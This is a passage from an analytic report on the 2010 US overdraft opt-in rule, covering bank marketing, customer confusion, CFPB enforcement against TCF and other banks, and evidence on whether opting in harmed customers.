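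Some of Chase's materials made it look as though coverage was the default. Its online form said that opting in took effect immediately, while declining could take until the second business day. A flyer told customers who did not want coverage that a banker could "remove this service". Willis argues that this impression was false, which is clearly right for new accounts, since they started without coverage. But when a customer posted the online form in July 2010, older accounts still had coverage under the transition rules, so the bank did have a service to remove from them.

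Other institutions gave explicit advice. Two credit unions told their members, "The majority of our members prefer having this service." The identical wording suggests a shared template. The statement may have been true at some small institutions, but it would have been false at the large banks in the CFPB's study. Either way, customers could not tell from it whether the members who preferred the service had finances like their own.

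People may also stick with a default because they have lived with it and come to like it. Someone who has a few card payments declined might find that most purchases can wait, or that a linked savings account costs less than overdraft fees. But banks asked many customers to choose before they had experienced the new default.

### Confusion about checks and declined cards

People who can't work out their options tend to do nothing, so confusion usually favors the default. Overdraft coverage was confusing enough to have this effect. Banks sold it under names such as "Courtesy Pay", "Account Protector" and "Bounce Protection", alongside cheaper services with similar names. The Federal Reserve's model form used "standard overdraft practices" both for what happened under the default and for the fees customers agreed to by opting in. The difference between checks and card payments was also hard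 to follow, especially when some banks called their debit cards "check cards".

But customers could also opt in for benefits they would not get, and two misunderstandings made this likely. One was that opting in would stop checks from bouncing, although the choice had no effect on checks. The other was that the bank would charge a fee for a declined card purchase, although there was no such fee.

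Banks' marketing encouraged both beliefs. The Center for Responsible Lending's *Survey finds low opt-in rate, high number of misperceptions* quotes one bank that told customers they could save money "by avoiding retailers' returned check fees". Another bank described its program as protection from the "cost and embarrassment" of a denied transaction. The center, which campaigns against high overdraft fees, took its quotations from what it called a representative sample of banks. The quotations don't show how many customers saw these claims.

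The center also surveyed customers about their reasons for opting in, and published the results in April 2011. It questioned 916 adults who actively used a checking account, of whom 33% said that they had opted in. Of that third:

- 64% said that an important reason was to avoid bouncing paper checks;
- 60% said that an important reason was to avoid a fee if their debit card was declined;
- almost half said that stopping the bank's requests was a factor.

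The American Bankers Association objected that the survey had suggested these mistakes to people, and its spokeswoman, Nessa Feddis, called them "confusing, trick answers". CBS News' *Scared Stupid* printed the question so that readers could judge. The question listed nine possible reasons in random order and asked people to rate each on a five-point scale from "very important" to "not a factor at all". Its introduction warned that some of the statements might not be true for their bank.

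The objection is stronger for the declined-card result than for the one about checks. The statement about declined cards presented the nonexistent fee as a fact, so someone who had never thought about it might have accepted it and rated it as important. The statement about checks concerned only whether people had wanted to keep their paper checks from bouncing, and it included no false claim. The result on repeated requests is weaker in another way, because a reason can be "a factor" without being important, but it is the only figure here that directly supports Willis's claim that persistence wore people down.

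It is also unclear how well the respondents represent customers who opted in. Only about 300 people gave reasons (33% of 916), so even a perfectly random sample would have a margin of error between five and six percentage points. The survey's 33% opt-in rate is also about twice the rate in large banks' own records. Another telephone survey, conducted by Consumers Union in the fall of 2010, found that 22% of 1,014 adults had opted in, according to American Banker's *Consumers Avoiding Overdraft Coverage*.

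Higher rates at small banks could explain part of the difference. But some people who told the center they had opted in may have been thinking of check coverage or a linked savings account. For them, avoiding bounced checks would have been a sensible reason. They would still have been confused about the choice, but not necessarily because a bank had misled them into opting in.

The survey is therefore good evidence that many customers misunderstood the choice, but weaker evidence that marketing caused the misunderstanding. Banks charge for returned checks, and some prepaid cards carry a fee for declined purchases, so people could have formed the same mistaken beliefs on their own. Willis and the 2012 advocacy comments both rely on this survey, so their figures don't independently confirm it.

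### Whether customers knew they had opted in

In its surveys, Pew asked people who had paid an overdraft fee whether they had signed up for the coverage. For the first survey, Pew commissioned a polling firm, Social Science Research Solutions, which interviewed 6,043 adults in March and April 2012. Of these, 606 had paid an overdraft fee in the past year after using a debit card to buy something or withdraw money. The Pew Center on the States reports that 54% of the 606 said they had not chosen to sign up for coverage with a fee for each overdraft, 37% said they had, and 8% did not know. The margin of error was about four percentage points.

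Pew Charitable Trusts surveyed 1,804 people in December 2013 and again found that more than half of those who had paid a debit card overdraft fee did not believe they had opted in. American Banker's *Consumers Said to Remain Befuddled on Overdraft Fees* gives the figure as 52%, too close to the earlier 54% to show any improvement.

Pew was campaigning for stricter overdraft rules at the time, but its question was more neutral than the Center for Responsible Lending's. Pew asked whether people had signed up "as far as you know" and did not suggest a reason. Willis also doubts that people would have hidden their consent out of embarrassment, because banks had spent months telling them that opting in was sensible. However, someone who has just paid a $35 fee may be reluctant to admit having agreed to it.

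The 54% applies only to people who had paid a fee and excludes customers who opted in but never overdrew, so it does not mean that half of all opted-in customers were unaware of their choice.

Some of these people had probably ticked a box while opening an account and forgotten it, or agreed on the telephone without realizing what they had agreed to. On a joint account, the other holder could have consented. Some fees may have come from subscriptions or other recurring payments, which the rule did not cover. In other cases the bank may have charged customers who had never validly opted in, and regulators later faulted several banks for doing so.

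## Where did regulators find that the selling broke the law?

Between 2015 and 2023, the CFPB brought cases against five large banks for charging overdraft fees without valid consent or for misleading customers into giving it. The fullest account of how a bank organized its selling comes from the case against TCF National Bank, which had about 360 branches, mostly in the Midwest. The other cases involved Regions, Santander, TD Bank and Atlantic Union. All five banks settled without a trial on the facts, so the evidence consists of accusations, regulators' findings and one judge's ruling on what the law covers.

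The CFPB relied mainly on Regulation E and on the Consumer Financial Protection Act of 2010, which bans unfair, deceptive and abusive practices in consumer finance. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable customer about something that matters. It can be abusive if it seriously interferes with a customer's ability to understand the terms.

### What the CFPB alleged about TCF

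TCF earned little from credit cards and mortgages and depended heavily on fees. In late 2009 it estimated that the new consent rule put $182 million a year at risk, according to the CFPB's *Complaint*, filed on January 19, 2017.

Before the rule took effect, TCF started testing ways to ask for consent. It found that 33% of customers opted in when they made the choice while looking at the required notice, compared with 77% when they made it while agreeing to the account's other terms. An internal memo reported that a one-sentence explanation was "99% successful" and listed explaining too much as a mistake.

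TCF's test measured a gap of 44 percentage points at one bank selling one service. Willis's evidence included no such measurement. The complaint gives no sample sizes and does not explain how TCF assigned customers to each version, so the true effect could be smaller or larger.

The CFPB alleged that TCF then made the more successful version part of its branch procedure. An employee handed the new customer the notice, called it the federally prescribed notice about overdrafts, and usually put it straight into a folder. The customer then went through the account agreement, where the opt-in choice came after four items that the customer had to initial to open the account.

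Employees had a script only for the opt-in item. They were instructed to tell customers that initialing it would allow TCF to pay overdrafts on ATM and everyday debit card transactions, and that checks and recurring payments were not affected. The script omitted any mention of fees. One of the four required items was an acknowledgment of overdraft fees, and the opt-in item had its own written disclosure, but the CFPB alleged that customers rarely read the disclosure by that stage. Former employees testified that many customers thought they had to initial the opt-in item too.

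If a customer hesitated, employees described an emergency. One former employee gave the example of a car breaking down in a Minnesota winter when the driver has $50 in the account and the repair call costs $80. Former employees testified that they never gave examples of the risks, such as a $37 fee on a $4 purchase.

TCF telephoned existing customers and told them about changes that would limit the use of their cards. The caller then asked whether they would like the card "to continue to work as it does today". TCF treated a yes as a wish to opt in. The caller disclosed the $35 fee and asked for confirmation only after the customer said yes, and some scripts called for the disclosure only if the customer wanted to hear it. The executive in charge testified that customers usually disliked any change to their accounts, which shows why TCF expected the wording to work. Willis had found similar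 wording in other banks' advertising.

### Bonuses and opt-in goals

In 2010, TCF paid branch managers bonuses of up to $7,000, depending on branch size and how many customers opted in. Other branch employees could earn smaller amounts. The bank began phasing out these payments in early 2011. The CFPB alleged that, at about the same time, some regional managers began requiring employees to get consent on at least 80% of the new accounts they opened.

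TCF's official policy was that employees should not suffer for missing an opt-in target, but many believed they could lose their jobs over sales goals, which included opt-ins. One testified that TCF put her on probation because only about half of her new customers had opted in. The director of the Michigan branches wrote that two managers had opt-in rates of about 58%, against a state average of 78%, and blamed them for "overexplaining".

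In 2010, senior executives at TCF attended celebrations when opt-ins reached 300,000 and then 500,000. By mid-2014, about 66% of the bank's checking customers had opted in, more than three times the average rate at other banks.

### TCF's defense

TCF denied breaking the law and said it had clearly informed customers before, during and after their decision. It made two statistical arguments, which Cocheo reported in *CFPB sues TCF for overdraft program*, an article for the trade publication Banking Exchange.

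The stronger argument concerned customers who opened accounts online, where no employee could pressure them. Between 2010 and 2016, they opted in at a steady rate of 60%. This suggests that many of TCF's customers would have opted in without a branch sales pitch, although the website's design could also have influenced those who signed up online.

The 60% is more comparable with the rate for new accounts opened in branches, which averaged 78% in Michigan, according to the complaint. The overall rate of 66% includes older accounts, so it is not directly comparable. Some of the 18-point gap between 60% and 78% may reflect differences between people who open accounts online and those who visit a branch.

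TCF also said that only 341 of its 2.6 million customers, or about one in 7,600, had complained about the opt-in decision between 2010 and 2015. This is weaker evidence, because customers who don't know they have consented are more likely to complain about the fee than about the opt-in decision. Cocheo searched the CFPB's public database and found 33 complaints about TCF that mentioned overdrafts in the customer's own account. Many were about unclear balances or the order in which the bank processed payments.

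### The court's ruling

TCF asked the federal court in Minnesota to dismiss the case. In September 2017, Judge Paul Magnuson allowed part of it to continue. At that stage a judge must assume the factual allegations are true, so the ruling does not establish that TCF did what the CFPB described.

TCF argued that it could not have deceived customers because it had given them the notice required by federal law. In its *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2017), the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota rejected this argument because accurate documents do not protect a bank if its conduct as a whole leaves a misleading impression. The claims of deceptive and abusive treatment of new customers could proceed, but only for conduct from July 21, 2011, when the 2010 act took effect.

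Judge Magnuson dismissed the Regulation E claims with prejudice, so the CFPB could not bring them again. Under that regulation, a bank must give customers a "reasonable opportunity" to consent and must obtain their "affirmative consent". The CFPB argued that TCF had met neither requirement when customers did not understand the choice. But Magnuson held that "reasonable opportunity" referred only to the means of consenting, such as a form or a telephone line, and that "affirmative consent" meant express consent, not informed consent. TCF had obtained customers' initials or a spoken yes.

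This ruling considerably weakened the case. The CFPB lost its entire claim over the telephone campaign because it had challenged the campaign only under Regulation E. The 2011 starting date also excluded the bonuses paid in 2010.

Bernanke had presented the consent rule as a way to help account holders make informed decisions. In his ruling, Magnuson read it as requiring banks to give customers information and get their agreement. On his reading, consent is not invalid under Regulation E just because the customer failed to understand.

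### The 2018 settlement

TCF and the CFPB settled on July 20, 2018. Under the CFPB's *[Proposed] Stipulated Final Judgment and Order* (2018), which the court later approved, TCF neither admitted nor denied the allegations. It agreed to pay customers $25 million, divided according to how many of the relevant fees each had paid. The penalty was $5 million, of which $3 million went to the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks and settled its own case the same day.

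The $30 million total equals about two months of the $182 million in annual revenue that TCF had thought was at risk. This comparison gives only a rough sense of scale, because the $182 million was a forecast of what the bank might lose, not a calculation of what it earned from improper selling.

The OCC went further than the court by making its own findings, which TCF also neither admitted nor denied. The OCC's *Consent Order* (2018) found that TCF had left some new and existing customers with a deceptive impression between 2010 and 2013, causing substantial injury. It also found that the written notices technically complied with Regulation E. The OCC acted under the Federal Trade Commission Act, an older law against deceptive practices, so the 2011 starting date did not limit it. This may explain why the refunds covered existing customers and accounts opened as early as July 2010.

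TCF said it no longer set opt-in quotas or paid employees for opt-ins, and agreed not to do so again. It also had to write to current customers who had opted in before May 2015 and enclose the federal notice. They could revoke their consent, but those who ignored the letter stayed opted in.

### Regions, Santander, TD Bank and Atlantic Union

The other four cases, against Regions, Santander, TD Bank and Atlantic Union, ended in consent orders. These are settlements in which a regulator sets out its findings and the company agrees to the terms. Regions, Santander and TD Bank neither admitted nor denied the CFPB's findings.

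| Bank and year | Main conduct at issue | Refunds | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regions, 2015 | Charging fees without asking for consent | About $49 million | $7.5 million |
| Santander, 2016 | Misleading sales calls and enrollment without consent | None ordered | $10 million |
| TCF, 2018 | Misleading presentation in branches and by telephone | $25 million | $5 million |
| TD Bank, 2020 | Asking for a decision before giving written notice | About $97 million | $25 million |
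| Atlantic Union, 2023 | Asking for a decision before giving adequate written notice; misleading calls | $5 million | $1.2 million |

**Regions** wrongly decided the rule did not apply to customers who had linked a savings account or credit line to their checking account. When both the checking account and the linked account ran out, it charged them overdraft fees without having asked for their consent. The CFPB's *Consent Order* (2015) found that a mid-level manager recognized the likely violation in August 2011, but the legal department did not learn of it until April 2012. Regions kept charging the fees until June 2012, and they came to at least $47 million. It had also told customers it would not charge such fees unless they opted in. The CFPB (2015) said the delay could have justified a larger penalty, but it gave the bank credit for refunding customers and reporting the problem.

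**Santander** hired a telemarketing company and, according to the CFPB's *Consent Order* (2016), paid it for each hour an employee worked, plus a premium of up to about $9 an hour if the company met sales targets. The company set quotas for its callers, sent some home without pay for the rest of the day when they fell short, and dismissed some who kept missing them.

Callers told people the service was free and that this was "not a sales call". Some said customers would face more fees if they declined, when the opposite was true. Others enrolled people who had only asked for information. In many calls, the caller briefly described the service, asked for the last four digits of the customer's Social Security number, and treated the answer as consent.

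Santander had learned of such problems during a trial in 2010. It paused the calls for a few days and retrained the callers, but kept using the same company until 2014. BuzzFeed News' *How One Bank Tricked Customers Into Paying Overdraft Fees* quoted a Santander statement expressing regret about the company it had hired.

The order barred Santander from using outside telemarketers to call customers about the service and from paying its own employees for opt-ins. Santander also had to ask everyone enrolled through the campaign to consent again, and had to stop charging those who did not. Customers who ignored the request returned to the protective default, while TCF's customers stayed opted in if they did nothing.

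**TD Bank** asked new customers in its branches to decide aloud on overdraft coverage before giving them anything in writing about it. At the end of the process, an employee printed a form with that decision already marked, and the customer had to sign it to open the account. The CFPB's *Consent Order* (2020) found that neither the spoken answer nor the signature was valid consent. Managers had told employees to present the coverage as free and as a feature that came with the account. At events outside branches, including at colleges, employees sometimes enrolled people without bringing the written notice.

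The CFPB (2020) estimated that TD Bank would refund $97 million to about 1.42 million customers. That averages $68 each, or about two of the bank's $35 fees. Customers who had overdrawn repeatedly and never left the program could recover fees only from their first period below zero or the first day, whichever was longer. This limit may exist because people who have paid a fee and stayed enrolled are more likely to know about the charge.

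**Atlantic Union**'s employees also asked new customers for a spoken decision before giving them adequate written notice, according to the CFPB's *Atlantic Union Bank*. In its *Consent Order* (2023), the CFPB separately found that the bank had misled customers by telephone. The case covered sales from 2017 to 2020, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Atlantic Union Bank to Pay $6.2M for Its Unlawful Overdraft Opt-In Practices* (2023), so such problems continued long after the first wave of marketing.

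### How pay, timing and records mattered

At TCF and Santander, the people who explained the choice had a financial reason to get customers to opt in. A careful explanation took time and could lose the sale. The banks' policies and scripts did not remove that pressure. TCF's employees feared for their jobs despite the official policy, and Santander's callers strayed from the approved script.

The timing of the written notice affected which law a bank had broken. TD Bank and Atlantic Union asked customers to decide before giving them the notice, which violated the order required by Regulation E. TCF gave the notice first, so the judge found no breach of that regulation, even if customers never read the notice. Regulators had to rely on broader laws against deception to challenge TCF's conduct.

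Records of consent were useful only if they showed how the bank had obtained it. Regions had not obtained consent from the customers with linked accounts, so it had none to record. TCF had customers' initials and TD Bank had signed forms, but neither showed what an employee had told the customer. Santander's case was easier to check because the calls were recorded. The CFPB could quote a call in which a customer asked whether this meant enrolling, the person calling for the bank said no, and the customer was enrolled anyway.

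### The dispute over proof of consent

The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2024-05* (September 2024) advised other enforcement agencies that a bank could be violating Regulation E if it charged an overdraft fee without adequate evidence that the customer had opted in. Examiners had found banks with written procedures for obtaining consent but no proof that employees had followed them for individual customers.

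The circular gave examples of acceptable evidence:

- for consent in person or by mail, a copy of the signed or initialed form;
- for consent by telephone, a recording of the call;
- for consent online or in an app, a secure electronic signature that shows what the customer did and when.

Such records would help expose cases like those of Regions and Santander, but they would be less useful in a case like TCF's, because a copy of the customer's initials would count as evidence of consent. The CFPB noted that a bank's overdraft practices could also break the law against unfair, deceptive or abusive conduct.

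The American Bankers Association (2024) and five other trade groups asked the CFPB to rescind the circular. They argued that it created new duties without the public consultation required for a regulation, and that agencies might apply those duties to past conduct. Regulation E requires banks to keep evidence of compliance for two years but does not prescribe its form. The groups also cited official commentary that allows a bank to show that its procedures reasonably ensured customers received the required disclosures, instead of keeping proof for each customer.

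The point about the form of records is persuasive, but the commentary helps the banks less because it concerns whether customers received documents, while the circular was about whether they agreed to pay fees. The two-year limit is also a problem, because consent lasts until the customer revokes it. A bank could keep a form from 2010 for two years, discard it, and still be charging fees based on that consent in 2024. The CFPB treated the record-keeping period as a separate duty and said that missing records still suggested that the customer had not opted in.

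On May 12, 2025, under new leadership, the CFPB withdrew the circular along with 66 other guidance documents. In *CFPB Revokes Guidance in Sweeping Rollback of Agency Policies and Priorities* (2025), the law firm Morgan Lewis agreed with the banks that the circular had added requirements beyond those in the regulation.

### The duties that remain

Withdrawing the circular removed the CFPB's advice about proof, but Regulation E's requirements on notice, consent and record-keeping still apply, as does the ban on unfair, deceptive and abusive practices. The circular had described itself as a statement of policy that imposed no legal requirements.

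Enforcement depends partly on the CFPB's priorities. By June 2025, Morgan Lewis had counted at least 18 pending court cases, across all subjects, that the agency had dropped since its change of leadership. State attorneys general and state regulators can also enforce the 2010 act, the OCC can bring its own cases, as it did against TCF, and some consumer finance laws allow customers to sue.

Other federal regulators, not the CFPB, handle enforcement at banks with $10 billion or less in assets. All five banks in these cases were larger, so the cases provide little evidence about selling at small banks, where surveys suggested that customers opted in at higher rates.

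## Did opting in harm customers, or did they want the service?

Opting in cost the customers who overdrew the most several hundred dollars a year in extra fees. Bank records make that fairly clear, although the exact amount is uncertain. Whether the service was worth the money to them is less clear. Some had few other ways to borrow and may have preferred a fee to a declined card. But many of the extra fees were probably for purchases that the bank would have paid without charge if the customer had not opted in.

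### Fees before and after the rule

The CFPB compared overdraft and NSF fees in the first and second halves of 2010, roughly before and after the consent rule took effect. It used only accounts that stayed open all year and sorted them into the same groups it used for its opt-in rates. Within each group, it compared the change in fees for customers who opted in with the change for those who did not.

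| Items, January–June 2010 | Change in fees, opted in | Change in fees, not opted in | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | +$28 | −$20 | $47 |
| 4–10 | +$6 | −$114 | $120 |
| More than 10 | −$107 | −$453 | $347 |
| All accounts, including those with no items | +$8 | −$12 | $20 |

(The differences are the CFPB's. Rounding explains why two of them are a dollar off.)

Heavy overdrafters who did not opt in paid $453 less, a drop of 63%, so they had been paying about $720 in six months. Their average number of items fell by 13.1, from 21.5, while the average for heavy overdrafters who opted in fell by only 2.9.

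The rule caused only part of the $453 fall. Some people had more than 10 items in early 2010 because they were having an unusually bad six months, and they would have overdrawn less afterward under any rule, an effect called regression to the mean. Fees also fell by $107 for the heavy overdrafters who opted in and so kept their old coverage. The CFPB treated that $107 as a guide to what would have happened anyway. Subtracting it leaves an estimated saving of $347 from not opting in.

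The subtraction measures the rule's effect only if both groups' fees would have changed by the same amount without the rule. They may not have, because customers who expected to keep overdrawing had more reason to opt in. The CFPB noted that this self-selection would make the rule's effect look too large. For example, if fees for those who did not opt in would have fallen by $200 without the rule, instead of $107, then the rule saved them $253, not $347.

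The first row of the table may reflect self-selection. Customers with one to three items who opted in paid $28 more in the second half of the year than in the first. Opting in can't explain the increase, because it only preserved coverage they already had. These customers may have been more prone to overdraw than their recent record indicated, and customers with the same record who did not opt in may have been less prone.

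The comparison could also understate the saving. Banks could charge existing customers without consent until August 15, six weeks into the second half of 2010. Some customers counted as opted in had also spent part of the autumn in the protective default.

Average deposits and debit card use did not change significantly between the two halves, so a general change in income or spending is an unlikely explanation. But some banks changed their overdraft programs that year for other reasons, for instance by capping fees. The CFPB also left out accounts that closed during the year, other bank charges, and anything customers paid to borrow elsewhere. The $347 therefore gives a reasonable idea of how much customers saved in fees, but it does not measure precisely how much better off they were.

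### What frequent overdrafters paid

Low and colleagues took a different approach, comparing frequent overdrafters who had opted in with those who had not, over the 12 months to June 2012. At the median, those who had opted in had 22 overdrafts and paid 19 overdraft fees, one of which the bank refunded. Those who had not opted in had 18 overdrafts and paid five fees. With a typical fee of $34, the difference is:

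(19 − 1 − 5) × $34 = $442 a year.

So the opted-in group had four more overdrafts but paid 13 more fees. The averages are higher than the medians because some customers overdrew very often. On average, the opted-in group paid 26.6 fees after refunds and the others paid 7.0, a difference of about $666 a year. That is close to twice the CFPB's six-month estimate of $347, although that estimate is for heavy overdrafters, a more extreme group.

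Low and colleagues sorted frequent overdrafters into six groups. The gap appeared in all six, but its size varied. The same calculation gives $272 a year for those with the best credit scores and $816 for those who overdrew most. Among those who overdrew most, the median customer who had opted in paid 35 fees after refunds, or $1,190, which was more than 3% of a typical year's deposits for these customers.

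People who overdrew only occasionally stood to lose much less by opting in. Among accounts with one to 10 overdraft or NSF items a year, the median customer who had opted in had three overdrafts and paid two fees, compared with two overdrafts and one fee for the median customer who had not. Opting in may have cost many of these customers about $34 a year, and some could reasonably have accepted that for the convenience.

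Because the groups had similar finances, self-selection is less of a concern than in the 2010 comparison, but it is still a concern. Bank records don't show how often people checked their balances or whether they opted in because they expected trouble.

The difference of four overdrafts probably understates how many overdrafts the default prevented. Low and colleagues defined frequent overdrafters by what happened after customers had chosen whether to opt in. If staying in the default kept someone to 10 items or fewer, the comparison left that person out.

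### How customers overdrew without a fee

Customers who had not opted in could still overdraw with a debit card if another payment cleared after the bank approved a purchase but before the store collected the money. Low and colleagues give an example:

1. A customer with $100 makes a $45 debit card purchase. The bank approves it and sets the money aside, leaving $55 available.
2. The next day the bank pays an $80 check, which takes the available balance to −$25. The bank can charge a fee for the check whether or not the customer has opted in.
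3. The store then collects its $45. Because the available balance is already negative, the card purchase also counts as an overdraft.

If the customer has opted in, the bank can also charge a fee for a purchase it approved when the account had enough money. If the customer has not opted in, the bank must absorb that cost. Checking the balance before paying would not have prevented this fee. Some banks did not charge it because they based the decision on the balance at the time of approval.

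Such purchases seem to explain much of the gap in fees. Frequent overdrafters who had not opted in had a median of 12 debit card overdrafts a year without a fee and none with a fee. For those who had opted in, the medians were one without a fee and 12 with a fee. Low and colleagues could not see the balance when a purchase was approved, but they concluded that purchases like the one in the example were the most likely reason for this difference.

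Customers who opted in paid about $110 in extra fees per additional overdraft at the median ($442 / 4), or about $86 using the averages ($666 / 7.7). They might have expected to pay $34 now and then for a purchase that the bank would otherwise decline, so the difference matters for whether the fee was a fair price for a useful service.

The true cost was probably lower, because the default prevented more overdrafts than the comparison shows. The count also leaves out a benefit of opting in. If a bank approved a purchase while the account was short, and the customer deposited enough money before the store collected, the customer would get the goods without an overdraft or a fee.

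However, this benefit probably wasn't very common among frequent overdrafters, because those who had opted in made slightly fewer card purchases than those who hadn't. Many of those who had opted in were probably paying mainly for delays in the payment system, not for extra purchases.

### Closed accounts

Customers who opted in were also more likely to lose their accounts. In 2011, the banks in the CFPB's study closed 8.5% of opted-in accounts against the customer's wishes, compared with 5.5% of other accounts. The rate was higher for opted-in accounts at every bank, and at several it was more than two and a half times as high.

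Opting in could have contributed to this. Most of these closures followed a negative balance that the customer had not repaid, and extra overdrafts and fees make that debt larger. But the CFPB did not compare closure rates among customers with similar past overdrafts. People who were running out of money may have been more likely both to opt in and to leave a debt unpaid, so the three-point gap does not show that opting in caused the closures.

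Frequent overdrafts don't necessarily lead to account closure. Some customers overdraw often but repay quickly each time, while a single unpaid overdraft can lead a bank to close an account. In Low and colleagues' data, banks wrote off unpaid debts on 3.8% of the accounts in the group that overdrew most. In two groups with fewer than half as many overdrafts, the rate was more than 11%.

### The case for informed demand

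Extra fees did not necessarily harm customers who understood them and valued the service. Michael Moebs, head of Moebs Services, made the industry's case in American Banker's *Two Years Later, Lessons Learned In Overdrafts*: "Too many people want this service and need it as a safety net."

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein makes a more careful version of the argument, quoted in Natasha Sarin's *Making Consumer Finance Work* (2019). He considers it plausible that opting in is a good idea for frequent overdrafters, because if they can't borrow from their bank, they may have to borrow elsewhere, which would be less convenient and might cost as much or more.

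The credit records that Low and colleagues used support the premise. In two groups that together made up 44% of frequent overdrafters, most people had no general-purpose credit card. Among those who had one, the median unused credit was $41 in one group and $63 in the other. Another 20% of frequent overdrafters had no credit score in the data, and few appeared to have a card. Only about a quarter of frequent overdrafters were in groups where most people had a card and the median unused credit was more than $800.

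For someone with so little credit, a declined card could cost more than the $34 fee. A driver who needs an $80 repair to get to work may lose more than that fee in wages by waiting. The fee is harder to justify for a purchase that can wait until payday.

Willis replies, citing a study of transaction records by Victor Stango and Jonathan Zinman, that most people who overdraw have a cheaper source of money that day, such as unused credit or cash in another account. This does not necessarily conflict with the credit records, because Willis describes overdrafters in general, while Low and colleagues' figures cover frequent overdrafters. The argument that people had no alternative is therefore strongest for the customers who paid the most fees.

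The net benefit to customers who could no longer overdraw also depends on whether they turned to more expensive lenders. Moebs Services' *Overdraft Fee Revenue Falls as Banks Raise Overdraft Prices* said they were turning to family, friends, pawn shops, payday lenders and loan sharks. A free loan from a relative would leave a customer better off than an overdraft, but a payday loan could use up some or all of the saving. The CFPB did not measure this alternative borrowing, so its $347 figure could overstate the net benefit for some people.

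Customers' choices are the most direct evidence of demand. Almost half of heavy overdrafters, who had the most experience with the fees, opted in. Customers also rarely revoked their consent.

But a choice is good evidence of what people want only if they understand it. Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar (2021), in *Rethinking Nudge*, argue that when learning about the options takes a lot of effort, people may leave a default without making that effort. A confusing choice can therefore make a default easier to leave, and the fact that people left is weak evidence that leaving suited them. Many overdraft customers misunderstood their choice. Some opted in to prevent bounced checks, which the opt-in did not cover, and others did not know they had opted in. Experience of past fees would not have corrected a mistaken belief about what the new choice covered.

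### What overdrafters said they preferred

Most overdrafters told Pew in 2012 that they did not want the coverage. According to Willis, more than 75% of people who had overdrawn in the past year would rather have a debit card purchase declined than pay a $35 fee. More than half of those who had overdrawn more than 10 times agreed. More than 60% of overdrafters said the coverage hurt people more than it helped.

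These answers are more relevant to the rule than the bankers' survey in which 96% of fee payers had wanted their payment covered, because Pew asked specifically about card purchases and stated the price. The most frequent overdrafters' answers are especially informative, since those customers knew what the fees were like. But the question was hypothetical. People who generally prefer a declined purchase might feel differently at a pharmacy, and those who had recently paid a fee might have answered partly out of annoyance.

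Pew's result is also consistent with some overdrafters wanting coverage. Up to a quarter of overdrafters did not say they would prefer a declined purchase, and among the most frequent overdrafters the share could have been close to half. A similar share of heavy overdrafters opted in at the CFPB's study banks, but they may not have been the ones who wanted coverage. Someone who wanted it could have ignored the bank's letter, and someone who would have preferred a declined card could have agreed to coverage in a branch. The CFPB had account records but no information about preferences, while Pew had information about preferences but no account records.

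### What happened to overdraft revenue

Moebs Services' *Overdraft Fee Revenue in the U.S. Falls to $31.6 Billion in 2011* gives the most widely cited figures for the whole industry. The firm estimated that overdraft revenue peaked at $37.1 billion in 2009 and fell by 14.8% over the next two years. The median fee rose from $27.50 to $29 during 2011, so higher prices hid at least part of the fall in the number of overdrafts. Revenue rose by 1% to $32.0 billion in 2012, according to American Banker's *Overdraft Revenue Makes First Climb in Three Years*.

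These totals are rough. Moebs Services put the fall since 2009 at 20.5% in January 2012, then revised it to 14.8% in March. It had also overestimated customers' demand. In American Banker's *Surprisingly Strong Opt-In For Overdraft Protection* (2010), Moebs expected overdraft income to reach a new high in 2011. Instead, by the first quarter of 2011, revenue had fallen for six quarters in a row, to an annual rate of $30.1 billion, according to ATM Marketplace's *Economic research firm says overdraft revenue on the rise* (2011).

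The 14.8% also understates the fall in fees that the rule could affect, because the totals include checks and recurring payments, which the rule didn't cover. Moebs had estimated that covered transactions brought in $20 billion in 2009. If the entire $5.5 billion fall came from those transactions, banks lost about 27% of that income. Some of the fall probably had other causes, including the weak economy.

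### Did the rule succeed?

Willis and Sarin, both law professors, disagreed about whether the rule had worked. Willis concluded in 2013 that the default had "dramatically failed" to protect frequent overdrafters from fees. In 2019 Sarin called it "a resounding success" that had raised consumer welfare. Both cited a fall in revenue of about the same size. Willis used Moebs's figure of just under 15% to show that banks still earned a great deal from overdrafts, while Sarin used a similar fall reported in banks' regulatory filings to show that customers had saved money.

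Sarin found that service charges on deposit accounts fell by 14% in the year after the rule and did not recover. Filings are firmer evidence than Moebs's estimates, but at the time they did not report overdraft fees separately. The Sunlight Foundation's *Data lacking on overdraft fees* (2011) points out that the service-charge line also included charges for stopping payments and certifying checks, and some ATM fees.

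Free checking accounts became much less common after 2010. Sarin attributes most of this decline to the Durbin Amendment, which capped what merchants pay banks for debit card purchases, rather than to banks replacing lost overdraft fees with monthly charges. Free checking declined mainly at banks with more than $10 billion in assets, the only banks the cap covered. The overdraft rule applied to banks of every size, and small banks depended more on overdraft fees, so if the rule were the main cause, free checking would probably have declined at small banks too.

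The argument is sensible, but Sarin concedes that the effects of the two reforms are hard to separate. The new monthly charges also count as service charges, so overdraft fees may have fallen more than the filings show.

Sarin's other main figure is that the share of accounts exposed to overdraft fees on covered transactions fell from 100% to 16%. That drop exaggerates the rule's effect on fees. The 16% comes from a few large banks, and some banks had never charged such fees. More importantly, most accounts had no recent overdrafts, so protecting them saved little money.

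The CFPB's data support part of each verdict. Its figures imply that accounts that opted in paid an average of about $100 in fees in the first half of 2010 and about $108 in the second, while the average for accounts that did not opt in fell from about $27 to about $15. If 15.2% of these accounts opted in, total fees fell by almost a quarter, as Sarin's argument would suggest. But the opted-in accounts' share of the fees rose from about 40% to 56%, which fits Willis's view that the rule left the burden more concentrated on frequent overdrafters.

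The two also disagree about how typical aggressive selling was. Sarin treats TCF as an exception and argues that many of the largest banks retreated from overdrafts. Bank of America stopped charging overdraft fees on debit card purchases in 2010, and its service charges fell from $8.5 billion in 2009 to $6.5 billion in 2010, according to the Sunlight Foundation. That $2 billion drop equals more than a third of the fall Moebs estimated for the whole industry over two years, although it includes other fees.

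Bank of America's decision to give up the fees complicates Sarin's criticism of Willis. It saved customers money, but it doesn't show that a default can withstand a bank that opposes it. *The Salience Theory of Consumer Financial Regulation* (Sarin, 2018) attributes such decisions to concerns about reputation and lawsuits. Willis acknowledged that some banks did not push hard for overdraft revenue, and concluded that the default had failed mainly because of the banks that did.

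Sarin probably also overstates how far banks retreated from overdraft. The 2018 paper says that Bank of America, JPMorgan Chase and Wells Fargo had "moved away from overdraft entirely", but the 2019 article describes much narrower changes at Chase and Wells Fargo, such as waiving fees on small purchases. Several of Willis's examples of hard selling also came from Chase.

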